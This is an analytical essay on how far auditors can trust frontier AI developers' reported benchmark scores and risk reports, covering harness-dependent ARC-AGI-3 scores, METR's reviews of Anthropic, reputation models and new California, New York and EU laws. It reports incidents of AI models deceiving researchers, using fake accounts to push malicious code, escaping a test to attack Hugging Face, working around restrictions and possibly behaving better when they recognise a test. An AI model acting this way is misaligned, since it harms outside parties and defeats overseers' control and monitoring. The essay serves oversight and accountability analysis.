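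OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch, which did the checking, admitted that it should have told the contributing mathematicians about this sooner. It then set aside some problems that OpenAI couldn't see, and it has continued to test released models itself.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta reported that its new Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417 there, which put it second. Meta's announcement said this was an experimental chat version. The publicly downloadable version came 32nd when the site added it. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and they changed their rules.

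Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. A few large developers could do this and then publish only the result they liked best.

Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if every vote is genuine. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good, and that each rating has a typical random error of 10 points. The highest-rated version will on average look about 20 points better than it is. If the versions really differ in quality, the developer also finds a better model this way, so only part of its gain is an illusion. (Some of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the site, and the operators disputed several of its findings.)

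This is the same problem as with unpublished trials. To interpret the published rating, an auditor would need to know how many versions the developer had tried.

### One model, two scores

The best recent comparisons come from ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. In July 2026 ARC Prize measured a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI then ran its model with different settings and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

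The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the game instead of cutting them off.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet partly accepted OpenAI's argument. He ruled out any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings available to every customer, provided the developer reports them and their cost. ARC Prize's check was arguably less fair than OpenAI's self-report, and ARC Prize changed its method.

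When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two setups and published both results on launch day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning. At lower reasoning settings, the standard score fell as low as 17.5%, while the adapted score never fell below 96.7%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so more computing doesn't explain the gap.

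OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize obtained this result itself, and OpenAI reported it accurately, but the score alone doesn't show how much depended on the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made this criticism using ARC Prize's published figures.

The gap was smaller for the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November it scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). News coverage such as Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) now mentions the special setup alongside the perfect score.

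ARC Prize has promised to label the two kinds of result on its leaderboard, but its summary table is easier to misread. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, two months apart, without naming the harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With the model's reasoning preserved, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, although OpenAI itself ran the test that produced the 38.3%. The improvement was large either way, but the gap between 7.8% and 99.9% reflects both a better model and a better setup.

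The same page lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on the standard harness. The higher figure presumably comes from an adapter too.

| Model and test | Dates | Higher score | Lower score | Lower as a share of higher | Main source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | December 2024, April 2025 | 25% | 10% | 40% | Different model version, probably also computing and problems |
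| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 38.3% | 7.8% | 20% | Harness |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | 62.7% | 63% | Harness |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | 100% | 70.3% | 70% | Harness |
| Claude Fable 5.2, ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | 97.7% | 79% | 81% | Probably harness |

An auditor who multiplied OpenAI's figures by 0.4, the ratio for o3, would have predicted 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness, twice the real result, and 40% for GPT-6 Astra, far too low. The ratio depends on what differed between the two tests and on the test's ceiling. Once a model scores 100% with an adapter, the gap can narrow only if its score on the standard harness rises. So the rising ratios in the table aren't evidence that OpenAI has become more honest.

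### When the higher score is the cautious one

The score an auditor should use depends on the decision it will inform. ARC Prize considers the standard harness fairer for comparing developers because every model gets the same interface. A customer who will use the model through OpenAI's own service may care more about the adapted score.

For a dangerous ability, the higher figure is usually the safer one to act on. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model scores 90% on a test of hacking skill. If the model scores 63% with a basic harness and 99.9% with a better one, a developer that reports only the basic result will seem well below its threshold. An auditor who automatically marked the developer's figure down would underestimate the model's ability even more.

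A developer therefore gains from exaggerating what its model can do for customers and from understating abilities that would trigger restrictions. Applying the same discount to all its reported results could not correct for both.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

Reviews of risk reports rarely produce two numbers to compare, so the table compares Anthropic's conclusions in a series of its reports with METR's conclusions from reviewing them.

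| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed that it was low, with slightly less confidence |
| March 2026 | Risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
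| October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models is low | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated AI research is low | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed |

"Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR (2025) began the series with Anthropic's pilot report on that risk.

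METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all five times, but its reasons suggest that it did not strongly trust the company's reports. In March, METR (2026) mainly questioned whether Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour were sensitive enough, since a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR accepted the conclusion partly because the model had already been in use for weeks without a major incident.

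The May review shows most clearly how much the report influenced METR compared with other evidence. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. A staff survey was central to Anthropic's evidence, but METR considered it weak because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging what it asked about.

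METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it reported this survey, though nothing in METR's account suggests that the error was deliberate. Another miscount came to light in August. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into outside computer systems without permission, and its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts, which it found while preparing material for METR.

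An evaluator's agreement is therefore weak evidence of how much it trusts the developer. Suppose an evaluator needs to be 90% sure that a model is safe, and its own evidence already makes it 95% sure. It will agree with a "safe" report whether it thinks the developer is scrupulous or careless. To measure how much the evaluator discounts the report, we would need to know how confident it was before reading the report and how much the report changed that confidence. METR's remark in May comes close to providing this information, and it implies that METR heavily discounted that particular argument.

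Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in response to METR's review of the first version, and METR expected similar changes to the section on automated research. METR published its original review in both cases, so readers could see its objections.

### The October review of misalignment risk

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" to "low", from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The rating covers the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own in important work.

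Anthropic built its case from eight claims. It argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that misaligned models might do. If all eight claims were well supported, any one of them could be wrong and the conclusion would still hold.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk from misalignment had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher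 risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This last point is the closest example in these reviews to a gap caused by selective reporting. Someone who read only the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. That doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead, because a company may have good security reasons to withhold details of how its monitoring fails.

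The agreement on low risk is also unlikely to last long, because METR accepted Anthropic's argument from limited ability, which becomes weaker with every more capable model. An argument from good behaviour or strong safeguards might still apply to the next release.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

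Two weeks later METR reviewed the section on automated research with much more access, but neither METR nor Anthropic had a measurement that could settle whether the models had crossed the factor-of-2 threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other outsiders can't easily judge which interpretation is better.

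### Results that a repeat test can't settle

Government evaluators run into the same difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several of Anthropic's models, and during one test Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, which might be because of better training or because those models more often realised they were in a test.

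The outsider's result matches the developer's, but the dispute remains. Repeating the test would probably produce the same good behaviour under either explanation, so an auditor would need another kind of evidence, such as records of how the models behave in ordinary use.

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra contains a similar result. OpenAI built a new evaluation to test whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the test consisted of 100 attempts, a score of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A bigger uncertainty is whether a model that behaves well in OpenAI's test would also do so elsewhere, and an outsider would learn little about that by confirming the zero.

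Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature given the state of the science.

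### Is there a usual discount?

For scores, evaluators mostly run the tests themselves, so they don't have to decide how much to discount a developer's figure. Epoch and ARC Prize publish the results of their own tests, and ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every developer, whatever its record.

METR sometimes accepts a developer's scores as evidence. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. It used a little extra information from Anthropic to support its conclusion. By September, METR was relying mainly on what Anthropic supplied about Mythos 5.1, including the 212 benchmark scores. Three weeks later, METR (2026) again ran its own tests, this time on Claude Opus 5.5, using five tasks over ten business days. It warned that it hadn't set out to verify whether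 Anthropic was complying with Anthropic's own thresholds.

An evaluator may rely more on a developer's figures even if the developer's reputation hasn't improved. In the Mythos case, METR may have used more of Anthropic's data because METR's own tests had become too easy. A regulator that saw an evaluator accept 212 scores could wrongly conclude that the evaluator trusted the developer, when it may only have lacked alternatives.

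When METR judges risk, it discounts particular arguments. It gave little weight to the staff survey and more to weeks of use without a serious incident. It cites sample sizes, the sensitivity of tests and missing evidence, rather than whether Anthropic has misled anyone in the past. The theory predicts this discounting, but it seems to depend more on the quality of the evidence than on who the developer is.

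It is much harder to establish whether evaluators trust some developers more than others, because all five reviews in the table concern Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. But the pilot was a single exercise that each company had agreed to join, so it can't show how an evaluator's trust responds to a developer's record over time.

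The published cases are also a biased sample. A score that falls from 25% to 10% makes news, while one that an outsider confirms usually doesn't, so the o3 and Llama cases are weak evidence of how often outside checks confirm developers' figures. The sample also depends on which developers allow reviews. METR could find the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic let it look, and a developer that refuses all reviews will have no such errors on its public record. Judging companies by the number of known faults in their reports would therefore penalise the more open ones.

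A larger and less selective set of checks could answer the question for scores. Suppose an auditor wants to tell whether a developer's figures fail an outside check 10% or 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, the auditor needs about 26 on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is dealing with the more accurate kind of developer. It could get that many from a single release by re-running 26 randomly chosen benchmarks out of 212, although one flawed harness might spoil several results and make them less informative. At five risk judgements a year, collecting 26 would take more than five years, even if somebody eventually finds out whether each judgement was right.

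## Whether the model's assumptions hold for frontier developers

Outside checks can establish how accurate a developer's past reports were, but using that record to predict whether its next report will be accurate requires further assumptions. Fudenberg and Levine's bound assumes that the developer might be a type that always reports honestly, and that its type never changes. It also assumes that auditors see many similar rounds and learn the truth about them. Events in 2025 and 2026 bear on each assumption. Since January, California law has also penalised some false reports, and the basic model doesn't include such penalties.

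### What could make a developer hard to tempt

A company is the honest type only if something in it blocks misleading reports even when they would benefit it. A legal charter might do this. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated with OpenAI before it adopted this structure in October 2025. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta won concessions to ensure that the company prioritises safety.

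Thirteen months later Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. But Bonta had negotiated over the charter and still sued, so an auditor shouldn't treat the charter as proof of honesty either.

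People inside a company can also override its charter. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days with a largely new board. Many of those employees held shares whose value depended on the outcome.

Employees can also make dishonesty riskier by speaking out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law. It protects only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

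Even a small chance that each employee will speak out can add up. If 20 people know that a "safe" report is false, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the attorney general, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. In the running example, an 8% chance of a check could be enough to keep a very patient developer honest. But colleagues influence each other, so their choices aren't independent, and they can reveal only what they know. Like a better audit, whistleblowers give a strategic developer more reason to behave like an honest type without turning it into one.

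### Rules that change

Developers revise the rules they promise to follow. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An auditor could watch OpenAI follow this policy for years and still not know how far it would relax its requirements if that happened.

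OpenAI has tightened its rules too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it described new reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, and said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. These changes are good for the next model, but they make OpenAI's earlier record a poorer guide. If a company has a 15% chance each year of changing how it reports, a report from three years ago has only a 61% chance of reflecting its current practice.

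### Admissions that fit both types

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press accounts, the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI's confirmation resembles an admission in the running example.

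How much an admission reveals depends on how often a strategic developer would make one. If it would admit to two out of three unsafe models, a single admission raises a developer's reputation for complete honesty from 50% to 60%.

But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful that month. In July its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena the day after OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Because outside pressure improves behaviour, it also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of character. If that kind of pressure would make a strategic developer admit nine unsafe models in ten, the same admission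 raises the developer's reputation only from 50% to 53%.

OpenAI may also have given up fairly little by shelving the model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about a month after the shelved model's planned release date. Customers also might not have wanted an agent that ignored its instructions.

Anthropic made a different kind of admission in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

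In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

An honest company would publish such a report because the events happened. A strategic company might publish it too, since the websites' owners could trace the activity and the company would look worse if they announced it first. The delay is just as ambiguous, because a company hiding the incident would have been slow to report it, and so would an honest company that hadn't noticed what its model had done.

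The second explanation is a difference in competence rather than honesty. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. A developer that can't see what its models do will publish false reports in good faith, and auditors should still discount those reports.

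A better test of honesty would compare what a developer volunteered with what it knew. The California complaint provides only part of the information needed for this comparison. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. An auditor with a full, dated list of incidents could count how many OpenAI had disclosed before anyone asked.

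### How many rounds auditors get

The running example assumed three releases a year, but frontier developers now release models more often. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*), and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That is about one flagship model every two months, not counting previews and smaller models.

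Outside reviews can also be frequent. In 2026 METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and assessed at least three Claude models. Its work on OpenAI that year included part of the four-company pilot and an after-the-fact investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

The running example needed at most about 10 rounds of distrust if auditors checked every report, and 23 if they checked none but knew how many models should be safe.

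| What counts as a round | Rounds per year | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release in the running example | 3 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| An OpenAI flagship, at the pace of late 2026 | 6 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| A METR review or assessment of Anthropic in 2026 | 7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

These times look manageable, but the last row is too optimistic. In the example, auditors learn whether the model was safe each time they check a round, whereas METR's reviews assess how good Anthropic's argument was. The last column also requires knowing the share of models that are safe.

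The example also assumes that three models in four are unsafe, which gives an honest developer plenty to admit. Suppose instead that 90% of models are safe, and that the auditor clears a model only if it is at least 99% sure the model is safe. The auditor then distrusts any developer it expects to hide more than one in 11 of its unsafe models. Each time a distrusted developer admits that a model is unsafe, its reputation is multiplied by at least 1.1, so a developer that starts at 5% may need up to 31 admissions to earn the auditor's trust. It has an unsafe model to admit in only one round in ten, so 31 admissions take about 310 rounds, or more than 50 years at six releases a year. Reputations for honesty about rare, serious dangers therefore build very slowly, even when every check is perfect.

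### Who chooses the auditor

The company under review usually chooses its reviewer, as in Gujarat before the experiment. Anthropic invited METR, decided what METR could see and kept the right to redact or veto some of the results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication.

Payment is less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat. METR's stated policy has been to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, although developers have given it free model access and computing credits. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded. But both still need access from developers, and Fudenberg and Levine's theorems assume a short-lived auditor, not one that expects to return next year.

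California's SB 53 still leaves developers to choose how much to involve outside evaluators. It requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to state in each model's report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by stating that they were hardly involved.

New York's new law, the RAISE Act, comes closer to the Gujarat remedy in that large developers will pay for an overseer they didn't pick. They will share the running costs of a new state office, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026). But the money covers administering the law, which largely means receiving registrations and reports, whereas Gujarat's central fund paid for new measurements.

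### Claims that only a disaster could disprove

A developer's claim that catastrophe is unlikely may go untested until a catastrophe happens. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% chance per year that its models cause a catastrophe, and the true chance could be either 0.1% or 1%. If an auditor initially considers both equally likely, ten years without a catastrophe would raise its confidence in the developer's estimate from 50% to only 52%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of that estimate would take about 330 years without a catastrophe.

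Smaller failures happen often enough to be more informative. If a developer promises tight control and then has dozens of escapes from test environments, outsiders can judge that promise even though an escape isn't a catastrophe. California's complaint cites the attack on Hugging Face to argue that OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight were misleading.

But such failures can affect a developer's reputation only if later auditors learn which developer had them. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. The office will publish anonymised, combined figures each year from January 2027. New York's incident reports will also be exempt, and its yearly summaries start in 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence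 Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed incident report could help an attacker. But an anonymised total can't raise or lower any one developer's reputation. If five companies reported 12 incidents between them, the most careful of the five could stand out only by publishing its own record, and customers couldn't easily confirm it was complete.

SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the state assembly's analysis. Developers therefore do not always have to report near misses, which would give auditors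 the most data.

### Tests that expire and stakes that grow

The theorems assume that the game stays the same, but AI evaluations change quickly. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, and by November one had scored 100% with a special setup. An auditor that had spent those months learning how accurately a developer reported its ARC-AGI-3 scores would have to start again with a new test.

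Accurate reporting on an old test is still some evidence of a developer's habits. It is weaker evidence of how the developer will handle a question with no standard test, such as whether a model is hiding what it can do.

The stakes can also change from one release to the next. When they stay constant, a developer with δ = 0.98 that auditors trust expects its future clearances to be worth about 12 of today's. It would therefore lie about a model whose clearance was worth more than about 12 ordinary ones. This problem arises when the developer expects one release to matter more than everything after it. Steadily rising stakes don't cause it by themselves, because they also make future trust more valuable.

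A system that could do most human work might be such a release. Forecasters disagree widely about when one will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it comes this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

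These aren't the same milestone, and the second group answered before much of the year's progress. They still give a rough idea of how many rounds might be left. Suppose a developer's reputation becomes worthless once the milestone arrives, perhaps because the developer no longer needs anybody's clearance. The chance that the milestone arrives before the next release then lowers the weight the developer puts on that release.

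The table starts from δ = 0.98, assumes six releases a year, and spreads the risk evenly over the rounds. It uses 50%, the middle of the range, for the first forecast.

| | AI Futures Project | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Releases before the date | About 6 | About 120 |
| Developer's patience after allowing for the milestone | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Floor on its payoff after 10 rounds of distrust | 0.06 | 0.19 |
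| Ordinary clearances that would make one lie worthwhile | 1.7 | 9.5 |

Under the long forecast, the theory works almost as well as before. Under the short one, Fudenberg and Levine's bound guarantees the developer little, and a release worth twice an ordinary one would tempt it to lie. Honesty could still be an equilibrium for ordinary releases, because that requires patience of at least 0.8. With only three releases a year, patience would drop to 0.78 and honesty would no longer be an equilibrium even for those.

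The assumption that reputation loses all its value after the milestone might be wrong. A developer with extremely capable AI could have more customers and governments to reassure, and a record of honesty would then be worth more than it was before the milestone. The developer's behaviour depends on what its leaders expect. A company whose leaders believe the short forecast has less reason to protect its reputation than one whose leaders believe the long one, even if both have the same record.

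### Reports that carry legal penalties

Some reports no longer depend on reputation alone, because California's SB 53 has required them since the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessments the framework calls for. They must also send the state confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

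The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A violation can cost the developer up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, and the state opened registration in November (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one will apply to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). On November 17, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes'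 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

New York's fines rise with repeat violations, so a developer's record directly affects how much it pays. Developers must also renew their registration when ownership of a model changes. This could help auditors with one of the problems in the theory, that a company can change owners without its customers noticing.

The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, manage the most serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining these companies in August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can also demand access to a model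 and evaluate it, so it doesn't have to rely on an auditor that the developer has invited.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main reports covered | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks, catastrophic-risk assessments, critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
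| European Union, AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | Model documentation, evaluations, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small compared with what a developer could gain by lying. If clearing a flagship model were worth $1 billion, a $1 million fine would take away only 0.1% of the gain, even if the developer were certain to be fined. In Pei's model of lying costs, a developer facing only that fine would behave almost as if lying carried no penalty. A European fine could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. But if the Commission detected only one false report in ten, the expected fine for a lie would be at most €60 million.

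### Enforcing a rule that the developer wrote

SB 53 requires each developer to write its own framework and follow it. This supplies some of the missing commitment, but it does not ensure that the promise is good for the public. In the running example, the developer's preferred promise let it call a third of unsafe models safe. The commitment is also loose, because a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

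One public dispute over the law is about this duty. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models, counting a preview, without publishing any tiers. Forlini reports that OpenAI is "confident" it complies with the law. The company says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. It published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under that framework, but the Midas Project says these don't cover loss of control.

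Anyone can see whether a tier is missing, just as they can see whether a clinical trial's results are overdue. Experience with the trials registry suggests that public visibility has little effect unless someone imposes the penalty. California's suit against OpenAI doesn't seem to test SB 53, because the suit's caption lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

Those older laws cover statements that SB 53 doesn't, such as an inflated mathematics score, which could mislead customers but isn't a statement about catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also used its general power over unfair or deceptive practices to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Florida has sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing serious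 risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

Investigations like these may do more by uncovering facts than by imposing fines. OpenAI's admission of over 80 losses of control came out through the attorney general's inquiry, and once it was public, every later auditor could take it into account. SB 53 also helps a little, because a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later find out what it left out. But a subpoena doesn't guarantee a full answer. California says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

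Much of what developers report still depends on reputation. SB 53 requires summaries of the risk assessments that are part of a developer's framework, so a company that ran an extra test outside it might not have to mention the result, unless leaving it out made another statement misleading. Judgements of overall risk are even harder to police, because a developer that sincerely and reasonably calls a risk low doesn't break California's ban on false statements, even if it is wrong. METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusions five times while criticising the evidence for them, and a state lawyer would struggle to prove that a conclusion was unreasonable when the outside reviewer had agreed with it.
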